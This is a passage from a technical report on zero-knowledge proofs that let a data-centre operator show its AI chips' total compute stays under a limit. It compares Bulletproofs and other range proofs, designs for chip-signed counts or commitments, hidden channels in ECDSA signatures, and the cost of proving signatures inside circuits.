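**Merging the equations.** The verifier now picks a random number y. Instead of showing separately that 64 quantities e₁ to e₆₄ are zero, the operator shows that e₁ + e₂y + e₃y² + … + e₆₄y⁶³ is zero. This is again a polynomial tested at a random point, and a false claim would pass for at most 63 values of y. One equation can therefore replace 64, and a second random number z merges the three that remain. After some rearranging, the operator has to prove one statement about an inner product, which is what you get by multiplying two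 lists entry by entry and adding the results:

- the first list contains each bit minus z;
- entry i of the second list is yⁱ⁻¹ × (its old value + z) + z² × 2ⁱ⁻¹;
- their inner product must equal z² times the hidden number, plus an amount that the verifier can calculate from y and z.

In the 4-bit example with y = 2 and z = 3, the lists are (−3, −2, −2, −3) and (11, 24, 48, 88), and their inner product is −441. The verifier's amount is −495, and 9 × 6 − 495 is also −441.

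The operator can't send these lists, because the verifier knows z and could work out the bits from them. It therefore adds the random lists, multiplied by a third challenge x. The inner product then becomes a quadratic expression in x whose constant term is the value to be proved. The operator commits to the other two coefficients before it learns x, then reveals the expression's value at x. The verifier checks this value against those two commitments and the original commitment to T − S. This works because adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum.

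**Halving.** The disguised lists are now safe to send, but they contain 128 numbers of 32 bytes each, or 4,096 bytes. To avoid sending them, the operator folds each list in half. For lists with two entries, (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), and a new challenge w, the folded lists have one entry each, and their product is

(w·a₁ + a₂/w) × (b₁/w + w·b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + w²·a₁b₂ + a₂b₁/w².

This is the old inner product plus two cross terms. The operator commits to the cross terms before it learns w, so the verifier can correct for them. If the old claim was false, the new one is false too, except for a few values of w. Longer lists work the same way, with half-lists in place of single entries. Six rounds reduce 64 entries to one, and each round adds two curve points to the proof.

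The proof for an n-bit range consists of 2 log₂(n) + 4 points and five numbers, so a 64-bit range needs 16 points. At 33 bytes per point and 32 per number, this comes to 688 bytes, as Bünz and colleagues state in their text. Their table of measurements lists 675 bytes, which is about the size after packing the points' sign bits together. A Fiat-Shamir hash replaces the verifier's challenges, and its input must include the commitment, because otherwise an operator could prove false statements.

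On one thread of a laptop processor slowed to 2 GHz, making a 64-bit proof took 29 milliseconds and checking it took 3.9 milliseconds. A 128-bit range, wide enough for the limit in raw FLOP, would add 64 bytes to the proof and double the proving time. The choice of unit therefore matters mainly for compatibility with existing software.

### Proving thousands of ranges at once

One Bulletproof can cover many commitments. The operator joins the bits of all the hidden numbers into one list and runs the same protocol. Each doubling of the list adds one round of halving, which adds only two points to the proof. In Bünz and colleagues' measurements, a proof for 512 numbers of 64 bits took 1,253 bytes, less than twice the size of a proof for one. Combining the numbers does not reduce proving time in the same way. Proving took 12.2 seconds for the 512 numbers, or 24 milliseconds each.

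An operator that had to prove a range for each of its 10,000 chips could make 20 such proofs. They would total about 25 kilobytes and take about four minutes to generate on that one thread. The verifier can save time by checking them together, because most of the work is the same for every proof. The first takes 764 milliseconds to check and each additional one about 51, so all 20 would take under two seconds. The commitments to the chips' closing readings, at 33 bytes each, would take up 330 kilobytes, far more than the proofs.

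The closest existing parallel to a compute limit is Provisions, a protocol that lets Bitcoin exchanges prove they are solvent without revealing customers' balances. An exchange could understate its debts by inventing accounts with negative balances, just as an operator could understate its usage with negative counts. For an exchange with 2 million customers, the original range proofs that prevent this took up over 13 gigabytes. Bünz and colleagues calculate that one combined Bulletproof would need less than 2 kilobytes. They also calculate that if the rest of the protocol were compressed similarly, the remaining data would be mostly the customers' commitments, at 62 megabytes.

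Several parties can also make one combined proof without revealing their numbers to each other. Each computes its share of the proof, and a coordinator adds up the shares. Data centres owned by different companies could use this to prove that each chip's usage lies within a range, but not that their joint total is below a limit.

Some software requires the number of values in a proof to be a power of two. According to Monero (2020), a cryptocurrency project, the range proofs for a payment with several recipients effectively round the number of outputs up to the next power of two. A single proof covering 10,000 chips would therefore take as much work as one covering 16,384, which is a reason to split the fleet across smaller proofs.

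### Other range proofs

Later versions of Bulletproofs produce smaller proofs and need no new assumptions. *Bulletproofs+* (Chung et al., 2022) reduces a 64-bit proof to 576 bytes. The saving is 96 bytes however many numbers the proof covers, as Monero notes, so it matters less for a large fleet than for a single payment.

*Bulletproofs++* reduces a 64-bit proof to 416 bytes by replacing bits with larger digits. A 64-bit number has 64 bits but only 16 digits in base 16. To show that every digit is valid, the operator uses a lookup argument, which proves that each of a list of hidden values appears in a public table, here the numbers from 0 to 15. The operator commits to the digits d₁ to d₁₆ and to the number of times each table entry occurs, m₀ to m₁₅. The verifier then picks a random α, and the operator proves that

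1/(α + d₁) + … + 1/(α + d₁₆) = m₀/α + m₁/(α + 1) + … + m₁₅/(α + 15).

If one of the digits were 20, the left side would contain a term 1/(α + 20) with no matching term on the right, so the two sides would differ for almost every α.

Another family of proofs does not use digits. Every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, and no negative number is, so an operator can prove that a number is not negative by proving that it knows four squares that add up to it. In a finite field, however, −1 can also be a sum of squares. With remainders after division by 5, for example, 0² + 1² + 2² + 2² = 9, which leaves 4, the same as −1. The operator therefore also has to show that the squares are small.

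*Sharp* (Couteau, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2022) made this approach fast. On the same laptop, its prover took 1.17 milliseconds for a 64-bit range, while the original Bulletproofs software took 20.6 milliseconds. Its proof for one value is also smaller than that of Bulletproofs, at 389 bytes, but it grows faster with the number of values. For 16 values it is 1,928 bytes, compared with 928 for Bulletproofs.

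The fast version proves only that the hidden number is a fraction within the range, which may not be a whole number. A finite field also contains fractions. In the toy group, where numbers wrap around at 11, one half is 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 wraps around to 1. Couteau and colleagues warn that using these proofs as a direct replacement in anonymous payments would allow real attacks, but they show that the weakness disappears when the committed numbers are already known to be small. T − S would be known to be small once the operator has bounded each chip's count by other means, but the individual counts would need a stronger proof.

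The table compares proofs for one 64-bit number.

| Method | Size (bytes) | Proving (ms) | Checking (ms) | Drawback for a compute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 675 | 12 | 2.5 | Slow for many values |
| Bulletproofs+ | 576 | about 12 | about 2 | Slow for many values |
| Bulletproofs++ | 416 | about 4 | 0.9 | Less widely used |
| Sharp (fast version) | 389 | 1.2 | 0.75 | Allows fractions |
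| BFGW with KZG commitments | 576 | 12.6 | 5.7 | Trusted setup |
| Groth16 circuit | 192 | 34 | 4 | Trusted setup |
| HashWires | 263 | 0.06 | 0.002 | Commitments do not add |

Christ and colleagues measured Bulletproofs, BFGW, Groth16 and HashWires on one server. The other times come from different laptops, so small differences mean little. The time to generate a Bulletproofs proof, for example, ranged from 6.5 to 29 milliseconds, depending on the computer and software.

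BFGW encodes the bits in a polynomial, and its proofs stay the same size however wide the range is. Groth16 is a general system for proving circuits. The versions measured here both depend on a trusted setup, a preparatory step that generates a secret. Anyone who kept that secret could prove false statements.

HashWires is the fastest by far. It commits to a number v by hashing a random value v times in a row. To prove that v is at least t, the operator reveals the result after v − t hashes, and the verifier hashes it t more times and checks that it matches the commitment. The full scheme splits v into digits to avoid trillions of hashes. However, the proof is sound only if a trusted party made the commitment correctly. A chip could be that party for its own count, but hash chains from thousands of chips can't be combined into a commitment to their total.

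Range proofs that resist quantum computers exist as well, but those that Christ and colleagues compare take from about 6 to 93 kilobytes.

### Range checks inside a larger circuit

All of these proofs start from a commitment outside the circuit. If the operator already needs a circuit to check the chips' signatures, it can compare the total with the limit there. It writes T − S as 64 bits and adds 65 constraints, one of the form b×(b − 1) = 0 for each bit and one to show that the bits, weighted by powers of two, add up to T − S. The same check on each of the 10,000 chips' counts would add another 650,000 constraints.

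Lookups reduce this further. The operator can split each 64-bit count into four 16-bit pieces and show that every piece appears in a table of the numbers from 0 to 65,535. The whole fleet then needs 40,000 lookups in one shared table.

The range check itself appears to take little proving time in Groth16. When Christ and colleagues doubled the range from 32 to 64 bits, proving time rose by between 0.2 and 2.4 milliseconds, from a baseline of more than 30 milliseconds. They conclude that a general proof system is less efficient than a specialised one for a lone range proof, but may be more convenient if the application already uses the general system for something else.

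The no-wrap condition also applies inside a circuit, but it depends on the size of the field instead of the size of the group. Groth16's fields are easily large enough, with around 2²⁵⁴ elements or more. Some zkVMs use fields of only about 2³¹ elements, so even 10¹⁴ would wrap around many times. In those zkVMs, the operator has to split large numbers into pieces and prove that it carried correctly from one piece to the next, as in long addition.

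For one total per reporting period, any version of Bulletproofs would work. None needs a trusted setup, and the difference between 4 and 30 milliseconds hardly matters for a proof the operator makes every 90 days. If the proof must also cover thousands of separate counts, the choice depends on who makes the commitments. If the chips signed Pedersen commitments to their counts, combined Bulletproofs could cover the whole fleet in minutes, without a circuit for the signatures. If the chips sign plain readings, the operator needs that circuit anyway, and the range checks add little to it.

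## Should the chip commit to its count, or should the proof check the chip's signature?

If a chip signs its plain count, the operator has to hide the count and the signature, then prove that the hidden signature is valid. The chip can instead hide the count before signing, so that the operator can reveal the signature for anyone to check. This spares the operator most of the proving, but the verifier sees values that depend on random numbers made inside the chip, and those values can reveal what the operator wanted to keep secret.

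One chip in the example fleet counts its usage in units of 10¹² FLOP. Its counter reads 2,000,000,000 at the start of the reporting period and 11,331,200,000 at the end, so the chip has used 9,331,200,000 units, or 60% of its maximum.

### Design A: the chip signs the plain count

The chip signs a reading that contains the six fields, with the count in plain form. The operator collects two readings from each of the 10,000 chips and keeps them private. It then uses a circuit to make one proof that all 20,000 readings are genuine and that total usage is at most T.

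The verifier receives only this proof and knows the number of chips from the registry, but not when each chip made its reading or which chips restarted. The parties could also hide the size of the fleet by padding the registry with empty entries.

The chip's signature makes this possible. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies claims that depend on an outside measurement, such as a laboratory test of a secret molecule. It proves that no general method can check all such claims while keeping the secret, even if the verifier may work much longer than the original computation took. To confirm a test result, the verifier would have to submit the molecule to the laboratory, so it would need to know the secret. If the laboratory signs its results, the prover can show in zero knowledge that it holds signed results supporting the claim, and the verifier doesn't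 need to contact the laboratory.

A usage counter is a measurement of this kind, and the chip plays the role of the laboratory. The impossibility proof relies on measurements that behave like random numbers, so it does not show that private checks are impossible for every quantity. The positive result is general, but it assumes that the signer signs only genuine answers and keeps its key secret.

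### Design B: the chip signs a commitment

The chip computes a Pedersen commitment, C = vG + rH, where v is its count and r is a blinding value. It signs the same message as before, with C in place of v, and gives v and r only to the operator. The operator checks that v and r match C, then sends the message and signature to the verifier.

The verifier checks all 20,000 signatures with ordinary software. It then combines the commitments into a commitment to the fleet's total, and the operator supplies one range proof that the total is at most T. The operator does not need a range proof for each chip, because each chip made both of its commitments from a 64-bit counter that only rises, and the signed boot count would reveal a reset.

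Engineers have already built a very similar system for electricity meters. A utility that charges different prices at different hours needs detailed readings, but these reveal when a household sleeps, eats and goes out. In *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010), the meter signs a commitment to each reading and gives the customer the blinding values. The customer's device computes the bill and sends it to the utility with the sum of the blinding values, weighted by price. The utility checks the bill by combining the commitments with the same weights. With a compute limit, the total also stays secret, so the operator needs a range proof.

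On one processor core, the customer's side of this protocol handled about 243,000 readings a second. A more general version also hides which price applied to each reading, so the customer must prove possession of a hidden signature on an entry in the price list, and prove some range statements. That version handled about 24 readings a second, even though it used a signature scheme designed for such proofs. Design A also requires proving possession of hidden signatures, and its signatures are harder to prove.

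### Design C: the chip signs a salted hash

The chip hashes its count with a blinding value, usually called a salt, and signs a message containing the hash. The verifier checks the signatures openly, as in design B, but cannot add the hashes. The operator therefore has to use a circuit to prove that it knows 20,000 counts and salts that produce the published hashes, and that the counts add up to at most T. The circuit computes hashes but does not check signatures.

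*VerITAS*, by Datta, Chen and Boneh, measures a trade-off for photographs that resembles the one between designs B and C. It lets a newspaper publish an edited picture with a proof that it came from a photograph signed by a camera. A camera has little computing power, so it signs a hash, and the newspaper must prove that the hash is correct. For a 90-megabyte image, this took under an hour and cost $2.42. A more powerful signer can instead sign a commitment that the proof system uses directly. The newspaper then proves only the edits, which takes under five minutes and costs $0.09.

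The saving would probably be smaller for a fleet of chips, because the 20,000 counts and salts total only about 0.8 megabytes. But VerITAS uses a hash function chosen to reduce the computation needed for proofs, and a chip's built-in hash function may require much more computation per byte.

| | A: signed count | B: signed commitment | C: signed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | Fleet size, unless the registry has padding | Fleet size, each chip's identity, reading times, restarts and firmware | Same as B |
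| What the firmware must add | A message with the counter | The same, plus a commitment on an elliptic curve | The same, plus one hash |
| What the operator proves | 20,000 hidden signatures, the certificates behind them and the total | One range proof | 20,000 hash openings and the total |
| What the verifier checks | One proof | 20,000 signatures and one range proof | 20,000 signatures and one proof |
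| Chip's random numbers that affect what the verifier sees | None | Blinding value and signature | Salt and signature |

The verifier's work is modest in every case. If checking a signature takes a millisecond, checking the fleet's 20,000 signatures takes 20 seconds. The messages and signatures together come to about 5 megabytes. From the second period on, only the 10,000 closing signatures are new.

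### Who should choose the blinding value?

A poor random number generator is enough to expose a chip's count in design B. Suppose a chip's generator starts from the same state after every restart, and the chip uses the same blinding value for its opening and closing commitments. When the verifier subtracts the opening commitment from the closing one, the blinding cancels and leaves the chip's usage times G, in this case 9,331,200,000 × G. Usage has only about 15.6 billion possible values, so a standard search that stores a table of intermediate results finds the right one in about 250,000 additions of curve points, which takes about a second.

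*True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) calls faulty randomness a common failure in low-cost devices and cites a design flaw in Infineon's cryptographic chips that left millions of security modules, passports and laptops vulnerable.

The fault could also be deliberate. Rial and Danezis note that a utility that supplies the meters could choose the seed of each meter's random number generator and later use it to open every commitment. In a treaty between states, the chip manufacturer may be based in the verifier's country. The operator couldn't detect a planted seed by inspecting the blinding values, because the output of a good generator looks random to anyone without the seed. Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2017) similarly write in *Anonymous Attestation with Subverted TPMs* that it is hardly possible to tell whether a computer's security chip follows its protocol.

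The simplest remedy is for the operator to choose the blinding value and send it to the chip with the request for a reading. This doesn't help the operator cheat, because the operator receives the blinding value anyway, and knowing it doesn't let them open the commitment to another number. The chip can no longer vary the commitment by choosing the blinding value, because the operator can recompute the commitment and reject any result that doesn't match. The same method works for the salt in design C.

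Smart meter designs already come close to this. The meter and the customer's device share a secret key and derive the blinding values from it, so the meter never has to transmit them. According to Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering* (2016), a guide for meter manufacturers, the key is 20 bytes and each reading requires three key derivations, three modular operations and one encryption. If the operator of an AI chip installed such a key itself, the manufacturer's seed would no longer matter.

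An operator could also re-randomise the commitment without telling the chip the final blinding value. It picks a random number u and sends the chip the point uH, which the chip adds to its commitment before signing. The chip must check that this point contains no hidden multiple of G. Otherwise the operator could send uH − 9,000,000,000 × G and erase nearly all of the chip's usage from the closing reading. The operator can use Schnorr's protocol to prove that it knows u, which shows that the added point leaves the count unchanged. Checking this proof takes the chip about two extra multiplications of curve points.

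Re-randomising the commitment after the chip has signed it does not work as well. The operator can publish a fresh commitment and prove that it holds the same number as the signed one. But the verifier needs to see the signed commitment to check the signature, and someone who knows a planted seed could open it. Re-randomising helps only if a trusted inspector checks the signed originals and other parties receive only the fresh versions.

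### The signature as a hidden channel

Even with a safe blinding value, the signature itself can carry a message in designs B and C. An ECDSA signature contains a number

z = (m + x·d) / k,

where m is the hash of the message, d the chip's private key, k a random number that the chip must use only once, and x a number calculated from the point kG. Anyone who knows d can solve this equation for k. A dishonest chip could therefore set k to a scrambled copy of its count, and a manufacturer that had kept a copy of d could read it. On the P-384 curve that NVIDIA uses, k has 384 bits, six times the length of a 64-bit counter.

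A chip could also leak its private key in this way. Faonio, Fiore and colleagues (2022) warn in *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID* that an outsider with the key could frame an honest signer. A verifier with a chip's key could forge a reading that put the operator over the compute limit.

The operator can't choose k in the way it can choose the blinding value, because anyone who knows k can solve the same equation for d. The operator would then be able to forge readings itself. Dauterman and colleagues solve this for the small USB devices that people use to log in to websites, by having the device and the computer generate k together. For an AI chip, the steps would be:

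1. The operator's server picks a random number and sends the chip a hash that commits to it.
2. The chip picks its own random number w and sends back the point wG.
3. The server reveals its number, and the chip checks it against the hash.
4. The chip adds the two numbers to get k and signs the message.
5. The server can calculate the point kG without knowing k. It checks that the signature used this k and discards the signature if not.

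Replacing z with −z in any ECDSA signature gives another valid signature, so the server's last step is to pick one of the two at random. This leaves the chip with no influence over the signature the verifier sees.

The device must perform two curve multiplications per signature instead of one. On the login device, authentication took 57 milliseconds instead of 23, and the change needed new firmware but no new hardware. The extra time would not matter for a chip that signs two readings every 90 days. The device can still leak information by answering slowly or not at all. An operator can hide the delays from the verifier by sending all the readings at a fixed time. Refusals leak very little if the operator retires a chip the first time it refuses. Dauterman and colleagues' formula gives a leak of about five bits over 40 signatures, which is roughly five years of quarterly readings.

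Faonio and colleagues avoid the back-and-forth by having a program outside the chip re-randomise each finished signature. That program holds no secrets for an intruder to steal. But their method requires a different signature scheme. Each signature contains 28 group elements plus two for every entry on the list of revoked signers, whereas an ECDSA signature is two numbers. Some other schemes allow only one valid signature per message, which leaves no room to hide another message in the signature.

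Design A avoids all these problems. The zero-knowledge proof hides the signatures, so nothing concealed in them can reach the verifier, and the operator itself generates the random numbers in the proof. Rial and Danezis recommend the same change for customers who fear that the utility has tampered with their meters, so that the meter signs plain readings and the customer proves that they have the signatures.

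### Using the curve the chip already has

Bulletproofs work in any suitable group in which discrete logarithms are hard, so the chip could make its commitments on the curve it already uses for signing. *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum, 2010) proposes this for electricity meters, in a design that needs only software changes to the meter. From a test on a laptop-class processor, the paper estimates that one such machine could check about 25,000 households' bills a day.

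For NVIDIA's chips, the curve would be P-384. Signing hardware may be able to multiply only the fixed point G, while a commitment also requires a multiple of H. Setting up an encrypted session usually requires the chip to multiply arbitrary points, so a chip that supports such sessions on P-384 can probably already compute the multiple of H. Otherwise the firmware could compute it in software, since even a second of computation would hardly matter once every 90 days.

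A 64-bit range proof would grow from 688 to 1,024 bytes, because points and numbers on P-384 are about 50% longer than on the usual curves. The engineering would be a bigger burden, since the common Bulletproofs libraries use other curves and someone would have to write a P-384 version and have it audited.

### Should the chips add up the total themselves?

Chips that can commit to their counts could also add them up. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the chips' guarantee processors combine their records and certify, for example, that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train. The operator would not need a zero-knowledge proof, because the processors would not reveal the individual figures.

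But someone who broke into the processor that certified the result could falsify the whole fleet's total, while in designs A, B and C a stolen key falsifies only one chip's count. The parties can also change the limit, the unit or the conversion factors without updating any chip, just as a utility that follows Rial and Danezis' design can change its prices without touching the meters.

### Old chips and new ones

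Design A suits chips already sold. All three designs need new firmware signed by the manufacturer, but design A needs the smallest change, a message containing the counter. It also protects the operator if the chip's closed firmware contains a flaw or a backdoor. However, the operator must prove that 20,000 signatures are valid, and the signatures use a scheme that wasn't designed for zero-knowledge proofs. If that takes too much computation, design C is the next option. The chip would compute one more hash, with a salt from the operator. But the verifier would see which chips reported and when, and the firmware would need the joint signing protocol to close the hidden channel.

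Design B is better for chips not yet designed. Petrie and Aarne already list a secure random number generator among the requirements for a guarantee processor. A manufacturer could build in the commitment, a blinding value supplied by the operator and joint signing from the start, and let both parties inspect the design. The operator would then need only one small range proof per reporting period. A state that wants to keep its chips' identities and restarts secret would still have reason to choose design A.

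## What does it cost to check a chip's signature inside a proof?

If the chips sign plain counts, as in design A, the operator has to prove that 20,000 hidden signatures are valid. Published times for proving knowledge of one valid signature range from 17 milliseconds to more than two minutes on a single core. Most of that difference comes from a mismatch between the elliptic curve's arithmetic and the proof system's.

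### The equation to prove

The equation behind an ECDSA signature, z = (m + x·d)/k, contains the private key d and the one-time random number k, so a verifier cannot check it directly. Multiplying both sides by k, and then multiplying G by each side, gives an equation between points. If R is the point kG, whose horizontal coordinate supplies x, and Q = dG is the chip's public key, it reads

zR = mG + xQ.

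Anyone can check this, because neither d nor k appears in it.

In the toy group from the Schnorr example, a private key of 7 gives a public key of 13. With k = 5, R is 9, and x can be 9 as well. For a message whose hash is 1, z is (1 + 9×7)/5, which is 4 when numbers wrap around at 11. The signature is valid because 9⁴ and 2¹ × 13⁹ both leave the remainder 6 after division by 23.

On the P-384 curve, x, z and m have up to 384 bits each. To multiply a point by such a number, a computer doubles a running total 384 times and adds the point whenever the next bit is 1. Checking that one point is the sum of two others takes three coordinate multiplications: one for the slope of the line through the two points and one for each coordinate of the result. A whole signature check takes a few thousand such multiplications.

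### Arithmetic in the wrong field

A few thousand constraints would take little compute to prove, but P-384's coordinates are integers modulo a 384-bit prime, while a proof system's constraints work modulo a different prime, which for Groth16 usually has about 254 bits. The circuit therefore has to emulate the curve's arithmetic.

Suppose the curve's numbers wrap around at 23 and the circuit has to multiply 20 by 9. The correct answer is 19, because 180 = 7×23 + 19. The operator supplies the quotient 7 and the remainder 19, and the circuit checks the equation. If the proof system's own numbers wrapped around at 101, the operator could cheat by supplying the quotient 3 and the remainder 10. The product, 180, would wrap around to 79, which equals 3×23 + 10, so the circuit would accept 10 as the answer.

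To prevent this, the circuit splits each number into pieces so small that no intermediate result can wrap around. A 384-bit number might become six 64-bit pieces, and multiplying two such numbers by the schoolbook method takes 36 products. The circuit must also carry from one piece to the next and prove that every piece of the quotient and remainder is in range. Frigo and shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, estimate that even with very clever shortcuts, doing the arithmetic this way takes 40 to 100 times as many operations.

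Checking one P-384 signature takes 4,429,227 constraints in a published library for Circom, a language for writing circuits, according to Pkg Stats' *ECDSA P384 implementation for circom*. Doubling a point takes 6,000 constraints and adding two points takes 4,352. Multiplying a point once takes 384 rounds of each, or about 3.98 million constraints, which is 90% of the total. The developers' test of the signature check ran for seven minutes on a 2020 MacBook Pro, and nobody has audited the code.

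Better circuits are much smaller. In an undated GitHub discussion, a user of the gnark library reported 564,007 constraints for a P-384 signature and 293,813 for P-256, a smaller curve common in phones and web browsers. A gnark maintainer found the numbers plausible and attributed them to recent optimisations.

An older Circom library for the curve that Bitcoin uses gives one example of how constraints translate into proving time. Its documentation, as copied on ecosyste.ms, lists 1,508,136 constraints and a proving time of 45 seconds on a 16-core server, or about 33,500 constraints a second. The prover also needs a 934-megabyte file of parameters from a trusted setup.

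### Working in the curve's own field

Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, at Google, avoid the imitation by building the proof system over the curve's own field. They designed it for digital identity cards. For example, a phone can prove that a state-signed document gives its owner's age as over 18, without revealing the document. This is similar to proving a signed reading from a chip, because the document contains a public key whose private half sits in the phone's secure hardware, and the phone has to prove that a second signature, made with that key, is valid. The state corresponds to the chip manufacturer and the phone to the chip.

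Most proof systems can't use P-256's field because they depend on a fast Fourier transform, a method that evaluates a long polynomial by repeatedly halving the problem. This works in a field of p elements only if p − 1 is divisible by a large power of two, and for P-256, p − 1 is divisible by 2 but not by 4. Frigo and shelat instead run the transform on pairs of field elements, much as complex numbers are pairs of real numbers. The condition then applies to p² − 1, which is divisible by 2⁹⁷. This takes about four times as much computation as a transform in a convenient field of the same size, so they designed the rest of the system to use the transform as little as possible.

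**Sumcheck.** The bulk of the work uses a protocol from the early 1990s for proving that a long sum has a claimed value. Take the formula g(s, t) = 1 + 2s + 3st and add up its values with s and t each set to 0 or 1. The four values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, and their sum is 11. The operator can prove this as follows:

1. It adds up over t only, which leaves the formula 2 + 7s, and sends that. The verifier checks that the values at s = 0 and s = 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
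2. The verifier picks a random s, say 4. The formula gives 30, so the operator now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 30.
3. The operator sends g(4, t) = 9 + 12t. The verifier checks that 9 + 21 = 30 and picks a random t, say 5, for which the formula gives 69.
4. The verifier calculates g(4, 5) itself and also gets 69.

An operator who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in the first round, and that formula could agree with the true one for only one value of s. In a large field, the verifier's random choice almost certainly misses that value. The operator would then have to support a false claim in each following round, until the verifier finds the error with its own calculation. A sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds.

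Frigo and shelat arrange the circuit in layers, so that each value is a sum of products of values in the layer below. The claim that every output is zero becomes a claim about a sum over the layer below, which sumcheck reduces to a claim about that layer at two random points. Repeating this through all 12 layers leaves only a claim about the circuit's inputs, so the operator doesn't have to commit to the intermediate values.

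The circuit stays small because it checks the equation zR = mG + xQ directly, which avoids reciprocals, and computes all three products in one loop. At each of 256 steps, it doubles the running total and adds one of eight precomputed combinations of the three points, chosen by the next bits of z, m and x. To keep the circuit shallow, the operator supplies the total after every step as an input, and the circuit checks all the steps in parallel. It has about 23,500 multiplications and about 1,000 inputs.

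The verifier must not see the private inputs, but the sumcheck messages would reveal information about them, so the operator adds a secret random number to each message. Before the protocol starts, the operator commits to the inputs and the random numbers using Ligero, a system that needs only a hash function.

The operator writes the numbers into the rows of a table, with some random entries in each row. It treats each row's entries as points on a polynomial and extends the row with further points from that polynomial, so any two different rows end up differing in most places. Then it hashes each column and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the hashes. The verifier later asks for random combinations of the rows and opens 128 random columns to check them. An operator who used numbers other than those it committed to would produce rows that disagree with the table in many columns. With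 Ligero, the operator proves that the sumcheck messages, once unmasked, would have convinced the verifier.

Opening 128 columns gives a cheating operator roughly a one in 2⁸⁶ chance of success on each attempt. The Fiat-Shamir transform lets the operator retry in private as often as it likes, so a verifier facing a hostile state might want lower odds. Opening about 190 columns would reduce the chance to one in 2¹²⁸ but make the proof larger.

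The field that suits the curve is poorly suited to hashing the message, because the hash consists mostly of operations on single bits. Frigo and shelat found that they could prove hashes almost ten times as fast in a binary field, in which 1 + 1 = 0. They therefore link two proofs, one in the binary field showing that m is the hash of the hidden message and one in the curve's field showing that the signature on m is valid. Google's *Benchmarks* (2025) lists 5.3 milliseconds for proving the SHA-256 hash of a short message.

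A dishonest operator could use one value of m in the first proof and another in the second. To prevent this, both circuits calculate a short tag, a·m + b, and the verifier checks that the tags match. Two different values of m give the same tag for only one choice of a out of 2¹²⁸.

The operator and the verifier must choose a and b jointly. An operator that chose them alone could set a = 0 and get the same tag for every m, and a verifier that knew both could compute m from the tag. The operator therefore first commits to m and to its own random share of a and b. The verifier then announces its own share, and the circuits use the sum of the two shares.

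An operator of AI chips would have to transfer the counts from one proof to the other in the same way, because a field in which 1 + 1 = 0 is unsuitable for adding up FLOP. The binary proof would extract the count from the signed message, and the other proof would add it to the total.

A proof for one P-256 signature took 58.8 milliseconds on one thread of a server processor in 2024, and a proof for three took 110 milliseconds. That is about six times as long as for BBS+, a signature scheme designed for such proofs. *ZK Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2025) reports that the older Circom library takes 140 seconds on one core.

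The system has since become faster. *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) reports 16.7 milliseconds for one signature and 38.3 for three on a Mac with an M4 processor. It also reports that three security reviews found no problem with the proof scheme, that the nonprofit ISRG has written a second, compatible implementation, and that the EU plans to include the scheme in its age-verification specification as an experimental feature.

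These times leave out the hashing and the certificate. The nearest published match to a signed reading is a proof for a 183-byte test document, which covers the hash, the issuer's signature and the device's signature. Frigo and shelat produced the whole proof in P-256's field in 332 milliseconds, and it was 291 kilobytes.

Nobody seems to have published a time for P-384. The method also works for that curve because p² − 1 is divisible by 2³³, which allows transforms far longer than this proof needs. The loop would have 384 steps instead of 256, and a 64-bit processor would need 36 small products for each multiplication instead of 16. Together, these differences mean the proof would take about 3.4 times as much computation.

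### Running the check as an ordinary program

With a zkVM, the operator could use an ordinary signature-checking program instead of a special circuit. This is simpler to build but usually much slower, unless the zkVM has a precompile, a built-in circuit for a common operation such as adding curve points.

*zk-X509* (Bak, 2026) measured both curves in SP1, a zkVM from Succinct, for a system that lets people prove they hold a valid digital certificate. Each proof covers three signature checks. The program took 11.8 million cycles with P-256 and 47.8 million with P-384, about four times as many, which is a little worse than the estimate above. A P-256 proof took about five minutes on an Apple M1 processor. Scaling that time by cycle count, one such processor would need about three months for 20,000 P-384 signatures. That figure is too high, because the five minutes include some work that doesn't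 grow with the number of signatures, but a fleet operator would still want faster hardware or a precompile for P-384.

The closest thing to a deployed precedent also uses SP1, to check reports from Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. Amazon's software signs a report on the code that runs in an enclave. Marlin's *On-chain verification of AWS Nitro Enclave attestations* explains that the report and all the certificates behind it use P-384 and SHA-384. NVIDIA's attestation reports use the same pair. Blockchain projects that run part of their system in an enclave need the blockchain to check the Nitro reports, and a blockchain charges for every step of computation.

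Espresso's *ZK Attestation Verification* gives the costs for one such project. Checking a report directly on Ethereum used 63 million gas, the unit Ethereum uses to charge for computation, or about $93 at prices on 8 January 2026. Checking a zero-knowledge proof that the report is valid uses about 260,000 gas, and the total cost is about $0.53, including $0.13 to make the proof.

Espresso sends the reports to a network of outside machines that make the proofs, so those machines see the contents. This does no harm because the reports aren't secret. An operator with secret counts couldn't buy proofs at that price and would have to run the prover itself.

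Anyone choosing a proof system would also have to check that it hides the prover's inputs, since many systems described as zero-knowledge only make short proofs of correct computation. The *Benchmarks Report* (2026) compares 15 proof systems on an Apple M1 and finds that seven do not hide the inputs. Miden, a zkVM with a precompile for elliptic curves, was the fastest of the 15 at proving an ECDSA signature, taking 346 milliseconds. Its proofs rest only on hash functions. The report names only two other systems that combine this with hidden inputs and full 128-bit security, so Miden must lack at least one of those two properties.

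### Signatures designed for circuits

The mismatch between fields disappears if the chip signs with a curve whose coordinates are in the proof system's field. One such curve is Jubjub, which was built to match BLS12-381, a curve that Groth16 and similar systems can use. Multiplying two Jubjub coordinates takes one constraint.

The usual scheme on such curves is EdDSA, a form of Schnorr's protocol. The signature consists of a point R and a number s, and the verifier checks that

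sG = R + hQ,

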